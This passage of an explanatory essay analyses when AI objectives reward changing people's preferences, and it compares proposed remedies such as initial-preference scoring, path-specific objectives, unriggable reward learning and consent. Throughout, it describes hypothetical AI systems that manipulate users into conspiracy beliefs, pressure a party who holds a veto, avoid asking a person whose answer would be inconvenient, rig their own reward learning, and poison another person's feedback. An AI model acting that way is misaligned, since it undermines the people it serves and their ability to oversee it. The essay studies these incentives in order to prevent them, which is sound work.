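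| Steps | Leave Bob alone (either objective) | Always expose him, real-time reward | Always expose him, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

Over $H$ steps, constant exposure earns $100H-200$ in real-time reward, while leaving Bob alone earns $10H$. The system makes up for the penalty of the first exposure by the third step. Final reward removes that penalty because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion, so influencing him is worthwhile even over a single step.

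Many people would want Diana's trainer to nudge her but the system to leave Bob alone, even though the numbers are the same in both cases. An incentive to influence someone therefore doesn't determine whether the influence is bad.

A defender of real-time reward could say that if the numbers are right, the later +100s outweigh the first −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes one can add up satisfaction over time and compare a person's scores before and after the change on one scale. They give an example where that comparison fails. A person originally scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, the same person scores everything 20 points higher, at 25 and 20. The person prefers being left alone both before and after the change. But because influence raises all their scores, influencing them once and then leaving them alone earns 0 + 25 = 25 over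 two steps, while never influencing them earns 5 + 5 = 10.

In another example, a robot and a human cook together in a version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each soup takes three onion deliveries and one plate delivery. The human starts out enjoying only the plate deliveries, but comes to like whichever job they do. Under real-time reward, the robot can gain without saying anything persuasive, by blocking the plates until the human gives up and carries onions. A human who has come to love delivering onions enjoys three deliveries per soup instead of one.

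Ratings given after the event come close to final reward. The people whose judgements train a language model usually read complete answers and choose the better one, and by then the answers may already have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this can reward flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information. The match with final reward is loose, because it depends on treating each word as a separate step and assuming that raters come to every answer in the same state of mind. If the whole answer is one step, the same training resembles an objective that counts only the next reply. When the raters are hired, the incentive is to influence them rather than the eventual users. A mediator scored by an exit survey has a more direct incentive to influence the parties it talks to, because they fill in the survey themselves.

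### Why long conversations favour influence

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about real-time reward for a simple class of cases. The person has two possible states of mind, an original $\theta_0$ and an influenced $\theta_1$. A particular action in a particular situation takes them from one to the other, there is no way back, and nothing happens by chance. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step in the long run, $s_0$ the starting situation and $s_1$ the situation just after the influence. Let $\Pi_0$ be the set of policies that never influence the person. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some positive number $\varepsilon$,

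$$\bar r(\pi,s_1,\theta_1)\;-\;\max_{\pi_0\in\Pi_0}\bar r(\pi_0,s_0,\theta_0)\;>\;\varepsilon$$

Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the system adds up its reward over a long enough horizon (number of steps).

If the system can satisfy the changed person even slightly better on average than it could ever satisfy the original one, changing the person is worthwhile in a long enough interaction. Reaching the influenced state takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed amount of reward. After that, the advantage grows by about the same amount at every step, so it eventually exceeds the initial loss, however large.

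The theorem doesn't specify how long is long enough. It also doesn't cover a system that discounts later rewards, because the total future gain may be too small to outweigh the loss. It doesn't strictly cover Bob either, because he returns to his old views as soon as the system stops exposing him. But the direct calculation for Bob gives the same answer, because the system keeps exposing him.

### Why short ones are not a cure

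Having the system look only a step or two ahead helps in some cases. A system can't learn a ten-step campaign of persuasion if its training covers only three steps, and it won't give up reward now for gains beyond its horizon. With real-time reward and a two-step horizon, it doesn't try to change Bob.

Clickbait is the opposite case. A misleading headline gets a click but leaves the reader disillusioned, so they click less later. A recommender that optimizes only one step ahead serves clickbait because it doesn't count those lost clicks. With a longer horizon, it counts them and serves ordinary news. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

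A longer horizon that removes clickbait may also make it worthwhile to build a habit that keeps people coming back, so neither shortening nor lengthening the horizon is always safe. In one constructed example, influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone earns 1 per step. Influence earns more in total for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and less for any shorter or longer horizon.

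It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. Around 2016, YouTube chose each video by how long it expected the viewer's whole session to last. The system chose one video at a time, but its predictions came from sessions in which earlier versions had chosen the later videos too. Carroll and colleagues show that repeated retraining like this converges on the policy a long-horizon system would have learned, if the predictions are accurate enough. They caution that real predictions are imperfect and that viewers change for other reasons, so nobody knows how closely actual platforms follow this pattern.

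The room example shows the short-horizon problem with two people. Its system changed A's preferences and set the thermostat before it counted the losses, as in final reward, so influence produced a lower loss than the compromise within a single dispute. Under real-time reward, the influence would take a day to work. The first day would bring a loss of 18 from discomfort and 8 from effort, and each later day would bring a loss of 2. Influence would therefore be worse than the compromise over one day, with a total loss of 26 against 18, but better over two days, with 28 against 36.

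### From one person to several

Researchers had modelled groups with changing preferences before DR-MDPs existed. In *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, Parkes and Procaccia (2013) consider MoveOn, an American advocacy group that has more than five million members and has to choose causes to campaign for. Each campaign changes members' views, which affects what the group should campaign for next. In their model, the state is the set of all members' rankings, the action is the choice of a cause, and a designer sets the reward. They warn that the policy with the highest reward may break basic rules of fair group choice, so their algorithms look for the best policy that obeys a given rule, such as never choosing one cause when every member prefers another.

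*Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (Kulkarni and Neth, 2020) works out when the reward in such a model agrees with utilitarianism, the view that a group should maximise its members' total welfare. Carroll and colleagues object that this line of work mostly ignores how its objectives create incentives to influence people. On their reading, the best policy in Parkes and Procaccia's model might begin with choices that everybody dislikes, if those choices make people's later preferences agree.

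Much recent formal work addresses one half of the problem, and some of it is about influence. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, propose modelling each user as having an internal state that the system's outputs change, while users' behaviour changes the system in turn. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) measures how far a person's preferences under one policy drift from those under a baseline policy, in total and per step. The baseline depends on cultural and developmental context and need not be inaction.

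Other work focuses on how to combine people's preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys a pipeline that collects human judgements, aggregates them into a model and turns the model into behaviour. An incentive to influence people would require the last stage to feed back into the first. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) studies whose preferences the end result reflects when agents see one another's positions and repeatedly revise their own. The model separates agents' private preferences from their stated positions, so the positions can converge without the preferences changing. The paper also notes that training on human ratings settles disagreements among the raters once, before the system starts optimising. Later changes in a person's wishes can't affect the score being optimised unless the developers collect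 new ratings.

Applying all this to goal conflicts takes a further step, which is an inference rather than a published theorem. Nothing in a DR-MDP requires $\theta$ to describe one mind. Carroll and colleagues themselves suggest letting the changing reward stand for the combined preferences of a collective. So let $\theta$ be the pair of ideal temperatures, $(a,b)$, and let the reward for a thermostat setting $x$ be

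$$R_{(a,b)}(x)=-(x-a)^2-(x-b)^2$$

If the only two states are the original (19, 25) and the influenced (23, 25), and the change is permanent, the best daily reward is −18 in the first state and −2 in the second. The theorem's condition holds, so a system that plans far enough ahead will change A's preference.

When a system serves one person, the designer has to assume that a more easily satisfied version of that person exists and that the system can bring it about. In a goal conflict, the other party's wishes show what that version would look like. By definition, no available outcome gives everyone what they most want, so in every period someone is less than fully satisfied. If the system can bring A to want what B wants, and can then provide it, both are fully satisfied.

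This assumes that the change lasts or is easy to renew, and that getting the new wish pleases A as much as getting the old one would have. It also assumes that the system can produce the change, which no theorem can establish.

### Paying for agreement

Developers might add a reward for agreement itself, for instance because a mediator's job is to bring about agreement. Boutilier and Procaccia analyse a similar reward in *A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability*. At every step the system chooses an option and earns one point for each person who currently ranks it first, so unanimity brings the highest possible score. Each time the system chooses an option, more people may come to rank it first.

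Suppose five flatmates hold a weekly film night. Three of them rank comedy first, thriller second and horror third, while the other two rank thriller first, horror second and comedy third. Suppose also that the system loses an average of one point of reward for each place it moves a genre up in someone's ranking. Making comedy everyone's first choice means moving it up two places for two people, which loses 4 points. Making thriller everyone's first choice means moving it up one place for three people, which loses 3. The system's best policy is therefore to show thrillers from the first week, although most of the flatmates want comedy. If each week's points count for nine tenths of the previous week's, thrillers earn 47 points in total and comedies earn 46.

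Boutilier and Procaccia's theorem covers any number of people and options, provided the system doesn't discount the future too heavily. Let $n$ be the number of people, $\gamma$ the discount factor (0.9 for the flatmates) and $d_i(x)$ the distance person $i$'s ranking must move to put $x$ first. The highest expected total is

$$\frac{n}{1-\gamma}-\min_x\sum_i d_i(x)$$

The first term is the reward the system would receive if everyone agreed from the start. The second is the least total movement that would produce agreement. A moderator minimises a similar quantity in minimum cost consensus, but nobody told this system to minimise it, and the term follows from rewarding the system for people's current favourites.

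The result is less general than it looks, because Boutilier and Procaccia chose the probabilities of people changing their minds so that the costs would match the distances. They wanted to justify certain voting rules, not to warn about influence, and they interpret the changes as people revising their beliefs about the options. Parkes and Procaccia's rule against choosing an option that everyone likes less than another wouldn't rule out the thrillers either, since two of the flatmates prefer them from the start.

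An explicit bonus can create an influence incentive where there was none. In the room example, suppose influence carries a penalty of 6 per degree for both people, so the system chooses 22 degrees, for a total of 18. Then add a bonus that the system receives only if the temperature ends up within one degree of each person's ideal, as it stands after any influence. Meeting this condition takes four degrees of influence in total, which adds a penalty of 24 and leaves a loss of 2. The total before the bonus is 26, so any bonus above 8 makes influence the better choice.

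Whether a compromise can earn the bonus depends on how the objective defines agreement. If both people must sign a statement that 22 degrees is acceptable, the system may earn the bonus by proposing 22 degrees. A compromise can't earn it if the objective requires both people to be nearly satisfied.

### Changing how the scores combine

Some of these examples add up the parties' satisfaction, which lets a large gain for one person outweigh a loss for another. An alternative is to judge an outcome by the party who does worst. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) compares the two approaches when an AI system has to pick one option for two users. One rule adds the users' ratings, and the other gives more weight to avoiding an option that leaves one of them dissatisfied.

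The rule for combining users' ratings can change the outcome. For example, two users might rate one film 5 and 1 and another film 3 and 2. Adding the ratings favours the first film, while comparing each film's lower rating favours the second. But if the system can raise the second user's rating of the first film from 1 to 5, that film wins under both rules.

The same thing happens in the room example. The largest loss is 9 at the compromise and 1 after A's preference shifts by four degrees, so a system that scores itself by the worst-off party's loss still improves its score. Judged by A's original preference, A is now by far the worst off, but the score no longer includes that preference.

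Counting only the largest loss does reduce how much the system will influence A. The four-degree shift adds a penalty of 8 and reduces the largest loss by 8, so the total doesn't change. The best shift is two degrees, which leaves a largest loss of 4 and adds a penalty of 4, for a total of 8 against the compromise's 9. In general, the system will influence A only if the penalty is below 3 per degree, whereas previously it would have done so at any penalty below 6. The reduction comes from putting a smaller number on the same discomfort while the penalty for influence stays the same, not from protecting the worst-off party. Averaging the two losses would have the same effect.

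A rule can avoid this problem entirely only if it counts something besides how satisfied the parties are at the time of scoring. The shift lowers both people's measured losses from 9 to 1, so any rule that ranks outcomes higher when everyone is better satisfied will favor it, before counting the cost of influence. This includes the Nash welfare function, which multiplies the parties' satisfactions together. Carroll and colleagues briefly tried sums, products and worst-off rules for combining one person's successive selves, and found that these didn't necessarily lead to better influence than their other objectives.

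## Objectives meant to remove the incentive

Most proposed remedies for an influence incentive exclude the parties' changed preferences from the system's score. This removes the *direct* incentive, where changing a preference raises the score because the score is calculated from that preference. It often leaves an *indirect* incentive, where the change raises the score in some other way, for example because the person stops objecting.

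### Scoring by the original preferences

If $\theta_0$ is a person's original state of mind, a system with initial-preference scoring maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

over the $H$ steps of the interaction. Nothing the system does can alter $\theta_0$.

In the room example, the objective always scores the temperature against the original preferences, 19 degrees for A and 25 for B. Shifting A's preference by four degrees and adjusting the thermostat to match therefore gives a loss of 26, compared with 18 for the compromise of 22 degrees. If the system shifted A's preference but left the thermostat at 22, the loss would stay at 18, so the effort would gain nothing. This holds even if A is easier to influence or the system tries repeatedly.

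But this result depends on A and B having no say in the temperature. Suppose B can block any setting more than two degrees below B's own ideal, which rules out anything under 23. If the system leaves B's preferences alone, the best setting is 23, where A loses 16 and B loses 4, for a total of 20. If the system persuades B to want 24 instead of 25, B will accept 22, and the total loss, measured by their original preferences, falls to 18.

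The first small part of that shift saves 4 per degree, but moving B takes 5 units of effort per degree, so in a single dispute the system doesn't try to persuade B. If the shift lasts and the system expects at least two disputes, persuasion is worthwhile. Over ten days, the best shift is seven eighths of a degree.

The remedy shifts the pressure from A to B. Under current-preference scoring, the system changed A's preferences because A was easier to persuade. Now changing them achieves nothing, and the system presses B instead because B has a veto. This pressure ends once B accepts 22, since the system then has nothing more to gain. Vetoes are common in mediation because a settlement that needs everyone's signature gives each party one.

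A causal influence diagram shows that the designer removed the direct arrow from B's preference to the score but left an indirect path. B's preference affects which settings B will accept, and those settings affect the temperature and therefore the score.

### Holding people to old wishes

Initial-preference scoring also works badly when people's preferences change for reasons unrelated to the system. Suppose A takes a desk job, sits still all day and comes to want 23 degrees. The best setting for the two of them is now 24, with a total loss of 2. But the system still uses A's initial preference, so it keeps the room at 22, where A loses 1 and B loses 9.

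A veto may even lead the system to try to stop people's preferences from changing. If B comes to want 26, B will block anything below 24, and the loss measured by the original preferences rises from 20 to 26. The system therefore gains by persuading B to return to the earlier preference, as long as doing so adds less than 6 to the loss.

Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Initial-preference scoring protected Bob from being turned into a conspiracy theorist because he started out disliking the theories. If he already believes them when the scoring starts, the highest-scoring policy is to keep exposing him to them and to restore his belief if he loses it. Periodically retraining the system may not help, because a person it has kept in the same state of mind will report the same preferences again.

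In the *Overcooked* example, carrying onions would change the player's original preference for plates. A robot that scores everything by that original preference therefore has a reason to block the player from putting an onion in the pot, even when the team needs it.

Initial-preference scoring can lock in people's preferences, but it can also push people away from the preferences it uses, as in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it. The assistant scores highest by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, although he now rates each step at −10. An even lower rating wouldn't change the assistant's policy, because the score ignores his later preferences. Whether this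 wrongs Derek is debatable, since he wanted poetry more than happiness, but the objective did reward the conduct that changed his preferences.

A related weakness is that a recommender will serve clickbait indefinitely if it always scores its recommendations by the preferences of a reader who still trusts it, because the score never accounts for the reader's later disillusionment.

Some recent work examines the problems caused by treating people's preferences as fixed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes between changes in moral preference that an AI system ought to follow and those it might reasonably ignore, and argues that failing to follow legitimate changes would reduce users' trust. It proposes giving some judgements more weight than others when the change is legitimate, and using training methods that tolerate noise when people's answers only fluctuate. A designer has to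 know why the answers changed before choosing between these approaches. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalisation doesn't solve the problem, because an assistant can infer what a user wants now and then treat that as a permanent target. It studies the problem across whole populations, where social norms change as well as individual tastes.

### Scoring by the preferences people would have had anyway

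A designer who wants to allow ordinary change, but not change that the system causes, can score each step by the no-action baseline. Carroll and colleagues call this *natural shifts reward*:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The system weights each state of mind by the probability that the person would have reached it by that time if the system had done nothing. When A takes the desk job, A's baseline preference moves to 23, and the system sets the room to 24. Persuading A doesn't raise the system's score, because persuasion can't change what A would have preferred without it.

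The indirect incentives remain, since B's veto is still a reason to persuade B. Derek's assistant still pushes him into poetry, because he would have kept wanting to be a poet if left alone, and the clickbait recommender still serves clickbait. Carroll and colleagues add that this objective rules out helping people improve beyond how they would have developed on their own.

Disputes raise a further problem, because the parties influence one another. Suppose that without the system B would have nagged A every evening until A wanted 23. A therefore wants 23 in the baseline, and the system sets the room to 24. But because the system settles the dispute, B has no reason to nag. The real A still wants 19, and loses 25 a day because the system acts on a preference A never formed.

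Estimating the baseline is difficult too. In one recommender proposal, designers treated as natural whatever changes a user would undergo if shown random recommendations. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find the reasoning promising and the execution lacking. They also object to any remedy that relies on causes alone, since some people welcome the changes a recommender brings about. (That proposal added a penalty for induced shifts, which its designers tested in simulation.)

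### Ignoring one route to the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a more general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They start from *delicate state*, their term for a part of the world that deliberate action can easily damage and for which designers can't easily specify a reward. A person's political beliefs are one example. There may be no acceptable way to rank the possible beliefs, so a designer can't simply reward the right ones.

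The system then maximises only the part of its effect on reward that doesn't pass through the delicate state. To score an action $a$, the designer picks a default action $\bar a$, works out how the delicate state $Z$ would develop after it, and puts that development into the calculation in place of the real one:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

This is the reward from taking $a$ and then following policy $\pi$, while $Z$ behaves as if the system had taken $\bar a$. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no control incentive over $Z$.

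The paper illustrates the method with a robot that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot can push that person into the river. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes the person in and takes the short path. A robot with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it sees no benefit in pushing and takes the long route. When the researchers made this robot act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then used the short path.

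In the room with the veto, the designer would treat both ideal temperatures as delicate. The system calculates as if B will go on wanting 25 and blocking anything under 23, so persuading B has no value in its calculation. It chooses 23 and accepts a loss of 20. Farquhar and colleagues class initial-preference scoring as a special case of their method, in which the designer holds the delicate state at a fixed value. The two methods give different results when a preference affects more than the score, as B's does here because it also determines what B vetoes. Using the fixed value only in the score leaves an incentive to persuade B, which the designer can remove by using that value everywhere the preference has an effect.

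The choice of default also affects lock-in. The designer can simulate a trusted policy, apply a rule for how preferences usually develop, or hold preferences at their current values each time the system makes a decision. With the last option, a preference that changes for outside reasons counts from the next decision onwards.

A path-specific objective gives the system no reason to change the delicate state, but the system may still change it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also need to assume *stability*, meaning that actions not aimed at the delicate state are unlikely to harm it. This assumption fails in their own simulation, where ten types of user received articles on ten topics, became more interested in whatever they saw, and returned more often when they liked the recommendations. Every ten steps, the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful.

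The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent more training time. Preferences still drifted, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. Any accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, and in this simulation that was enough to change their preferences. Farquhar and colleagues mention a worse possibility, in which the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them.

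A mediator could have the same problem. If it sets the room to 22 degrees every day, A may get used to the warmth even if the system never sends A a message. The designer must also decide which parts of a person are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical choice, and must observe those parts well enough to predict them. Experiments generally can't identify these path-specific effects over more than one step, so the calculation depends on a simulation or further assumptions. A mediator that treats beliefs as delicate is also not rewarded for correcting a mistaken belief, even when that belief is the only cause of the conflict.

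### Banning or capping change

A designer worried about accidents can forbid change itself. Carroll and colleagues' *constrained real-time reward* lets the system maximise satisfaction at each step, but only with policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been:

$$P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)=P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

By definition, a policy that meets this condition can't influence anyone. The condition rules out persuading B to give up the veto and pushing Derek into poetry, but it also rules out almost everything else. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy that meets it is doing nothing. It also covers side effects, so a mediator couldn't keep the room at 22 degrees if that would slowly change A's taste.

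*Constructive Alignment* replaces the ban with caps on how far a person's preferences drift from the baseline, both at each step and in total:

$$\Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every } t,\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)\le K$$

Here $\Delta(t)$ is the distance at step $t$, and $K$ is the total budget. A lasting shift uses more of the budget each day. With a budget of 10, the system could hold A one degree from the baseline for ten days, or four degrees for two. This reduces the advantage that lasting influence has when disputes repeat.

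The incentive is still as strong as before up to the cap. If a system with current-preference scoring may move each person by at most one degree, it moves A the full degree and lowers its total from 18 to 14.5. The measure can also miss influence, because $\Delta(t)$ compares average preferences under the two policies. A message equally likely to raise or lower A's ideal by four degrees would register as no influence.

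*Constructive Alignment* combines the caps with other constraints. One requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not grow, which would block persuasion by falsehood. Another, *reflective endorsement*, limits how much the person regrets the whole interaction, judged by their preferences at the end. This has the same problem as final reward, because a converted Bob has no regrets, so converting him satisfies the constraint. Reflective endorsement therefore protects people only if the caps are tight enough to prevent the conversion.

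The proposal is a sketch that doesn't specify the distance measure, the budget or the baseline, and it leaves open what happens when several people's preferences develop together. It includes the caveat that a baseline of no intervention works poorly in some cases, such as addiction, where a person may need help to change.

### Learning what people want without steering the answer

So far, the designer has known what each party wants. A system that learns its reward while it works can also influence the result by steering what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The child can expect a reward of 10 after adopting banking as a goal, and 1 after adopting medicine. If the mother always recommends banking and the father always recommends medicine, the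 child effectively picks the career by picking which parent to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*. Let $e(h_n)$ be the average reward function that the process arrives at after a complete history $h_n$ of actions and observations. The process is *unriggable* if, from any earlier point $h_m$, the quantity

$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi)\,e(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. The system can learn things that surprise it, but it can't expect to push the result in a direction it chooses.

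An unriggable process can still be steered. Suppose each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, independently of the other. Asking either one gives the child an even chance of each answer, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the choice of whom to ask still decides the career. In a more extreme example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can arrange to receive the opposite reward. The odds of being rewarded for a white win stay at one half, so the process is unriggable, but the program is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

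The stricter condition is that the process should be *uninfluenceable*, so that the reward depends only on facts about the world that the system can discover but not alter. Writing $\mu$ for a way the world might be,

$$P(R\mid h_n)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n)$$

The child's process meets this condition if the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals what both think. Parties in a goal conflict disagree, so a system that adopts the wishes of whichever party it asks first can influence its goal by choosing whom to ask.

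Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated robots on a small grid with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The father was one square away and the mother two. Each turn reduced the robot's reward by 0.1. They took the mother's answer as the correct goal and compared an ordinary learning robot with one whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary robot did | Reward it expected | Reward by the mother's answer | Other robot's reward |
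|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visited the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations equally likely | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The middle row is the most worrying for a mediator, because the robot could predict the answer but avoided asking, which would have committed it to a goal with a lower reward. A mediator with the same kind of objective would have a reason not to consult a party whose wishes it expected to be inconvenient. The comparison slightly favors the other robot, since the researchers defined its way of choosing a goal as the correct one.

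A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on a hypothetical question fixed in advance. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a system told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now. The system could tamper with the result by writing in the envelope itself. If it is told instead to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, tampering achieves nothing.

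This method limits flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle most of it beforehand, including what counts as asking and whom to ask. The method also protects only the goal, so a system that knows for certain that B wanted 25 still gains if B gives up the veto.

### Changes that nobody would object to

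Rather than forbid influence, a designer could allow it whenever everyone would be better off. Carroll and colleagues propose a test called *unambiguous desirability*. A policy passes if every state of mind the person could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

The full objective, *ParetoUD*, also requires Pareto efficiency, which means that no other passing policy is better for one state of mind and at least as good for the rest.

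Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. *Constructive Alignment* objects that the objective is highly conservative because inaction always passes. Inaction always passes the first test, but the second can rule it out, as it does for Taylor.

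The test extends to several parties by requiring every reachable version of every party to agree, which is very hard to satisfy in a goal conflict. If the thermostat is at 22 when the system starts, any change takes it further from either A's ideal or B's. The same is true of every starting point from 19 to 25, so at 25 the system would have to leave A six degrees too warm. The rule therefore favours whoever benefits from the existing arrangement. The system can act only when the room starts out too cold or too warm for both. From 16 degrees, it may choose anything from 19 to 22, and the test doesn't determine which.

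Even the desk heater plan can fail the test. With the room at 22, buying B a heater and lowering the thermostat to 19 would give both people exactly what they want. But suppose the system could persuade A to want 23. That version of A would rather keep the room at 22 than lower it to 19, and the test counts that preference even though only the system's influence could bring it about. A system that is better at persuading people therefore has to satisfy more hypothetical versions of them.

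If the objective counted only the states of mind that people could reach without the system, it would permit the heater, but designers would again have to choose a baseline. Carroll and colleagues accept that their objective often leaves the system with nothing to do, and suggest that designers in that position consider whether to build it at all.

### Asking people first

Someone might want the system to change their preferences. Ashton and Franklin describe *meta-preferences*, preferences about one's own preferences. A viewer can enjoy a film and wish that she didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, because he feels he is missing out. People also care about how a change happens. They may welcome a change that comes from their own reading but resent the same change when someone else engineers it.

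They propose *preference-change consent*. Before showing a recommendation, the system would predict how it might change the user and ask whether the user is comfortable with that. They compare this with film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch. The system could also show users the preferences it has inferred. If someone has been watching 1970s musicals but doesn't consider that a real taste, she could say so, and the system would treat the musicals as an anomaly.

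Diana may be glad of a nudge to exercise, but Bob doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. The two cases are mathematically identical, so none of the other remedies can distinguish them, but this one can. To do so, the system must predict how its actions will change people and explain the prediction well enough for them to judge it.

Requiring consent also gives people a veto, so the system has an incentive to obtain their consent. Under current-preference scoring, moving A by four degrees lowers the system's total from 18 to 10. If A has to agree first, the system still gains as long as getting A to agree adds less than 8 to the total. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could try to change people's meta-preferences and then change their preferences with permission. They consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary ones, but leave open how easily a system could shift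 them. Recording A's answer before the system starts would protect it from the system's influence, but would also hold A to it, just as initial-preference scoring holds people to their first wishes.

In a dispute it also matters who gives the consent. B would be delighted for the system to change A.

### Assuming that people want similar things

When each person has their own AI assistant, one assistant may gain by influencing the other person, because that changes what the other assistant does. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) gives an example in which two people want different mixtures of two vaccines, and each has an assistant that learns their wishes by watching them. One assistant can poison the other person so that the rival assistant receives no feedback and can't learn what to make.

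Ward's remedy, the *shared value prior*, has the assistant assume that all people want similar things. The assistant can then learn about what its own user wants from the other person's choices, and poisoning that person would destroy this information. The assistant manipulates someone only if influencing their choice is worth more than observing it, and the assumption raises the value of observing.

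The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in a comment that this is temporary at best. He argued that once the assistant has learned all it can about its user, it can learn nothing more from the other person's choices, so the manipulation starts. He was also wary of building in an assumption that might be false. Ward replied that he had listed both problems himself. He suggested that an assistant might stay uncertain for longer if the users were also unsure what they wanted or if their preferences varied over time. He wasn't sure he endorsed the assumption, but he thought it was the right type of solution and had found it difficult to think of a more robust one.

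Goal conflicts make Shah's second worry worse, because they arise where people want different things. Two people who disagree about a thermostat may still have much in common, but an assistant that assumed they liked similar temperatures would serve at least one of them badly. Ward also warns that the assistant might interrogate the other person, and that some manipulation is informative, since whether someone gives in to a threat reveals what they value.

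He also proves that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way, and doesn't care which people behave in which way, then that person's behaviour contains no information about what they want. An observer who can't rule this out has a similar problem. Every remedy that relies on a record of people's preferences needs one made before anyone could interfere with it.

### The remedies compared

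Designers can combine these remedies, for instance by using a path-specific objective and asking for consent to the changes it would otherwise ignore. The table covers each remedy separately.

| Formulation | Removes the direct incentive? | Indirect incentive or influence that remains | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial-preference scoring | Yes | Persuading anyone with a veto, preventing change, pushing people into ambitions they will regret | Ignores people's legitimate changes of mind |
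| Scoring by the no-action baseline | Yes | Persuading anyone with a veto, pushing people into ambitions they will regret | Needs a hypothetical history, which may include pressure from other parties |
| Path-specific objective | Yes, for whatever the designer treats as delicate | Accidental change, and influence over anything not treated as delicate | Needs a causal model and gives no credit for helpful persuasion |
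| Ban on any departure from the baseline | Yes | None, if the designer can measure every change | Often permits only inaction |
| Caps on preference change | No, it limits the size of the shift | Influence up to the cap, and changes that cancel out on average | Somebody must choose the baseline, the distance measure and the budget |
| Uninfluenceable reward learning | Yes | Persuading anyone with a veto | Designers must settle most questions in advance |
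| Unambiguous desirability | Yes | Influence that every reachable version of every party accepts | Favours the existing arrangement and often permits only inaction |
| Preference-change consent | No, it allows shifts that people accept | Obtaining consent by persuasion, or changing meta-preferences | Needs accurate predictions of how people will change |
| Shared value prior | No, it makes observing people more valuable | Manipulation once the assistant has learned enough | Assumes a similarity that may not exist |

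## When a changed preference is a fair resolution

People in a dispute often change what they want for good reasons. A woman determined to keep a family business going may no longer want to once she hears how it has hurt her brother. A rule that prohibited all changes in preferences would forbid this kind of change along with the manipulative kind. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

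Institutions also change preferences on purpose. *Constructive Alignment* cites moral education, which Aristotle thought should train desire through habit, and public health work against smoking. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes meeting severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India. Their village had no reliable clean water, and they had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme set out to raise their awareness. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government.

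The programme changed the women's beliefs, since they had not considered themselves malnourished. But it also led them to want things they had never missed, and it created a new conflict. A system rewarded for keeping people satisfied would have had no reason to run the programme.

### What discussion does to preferences

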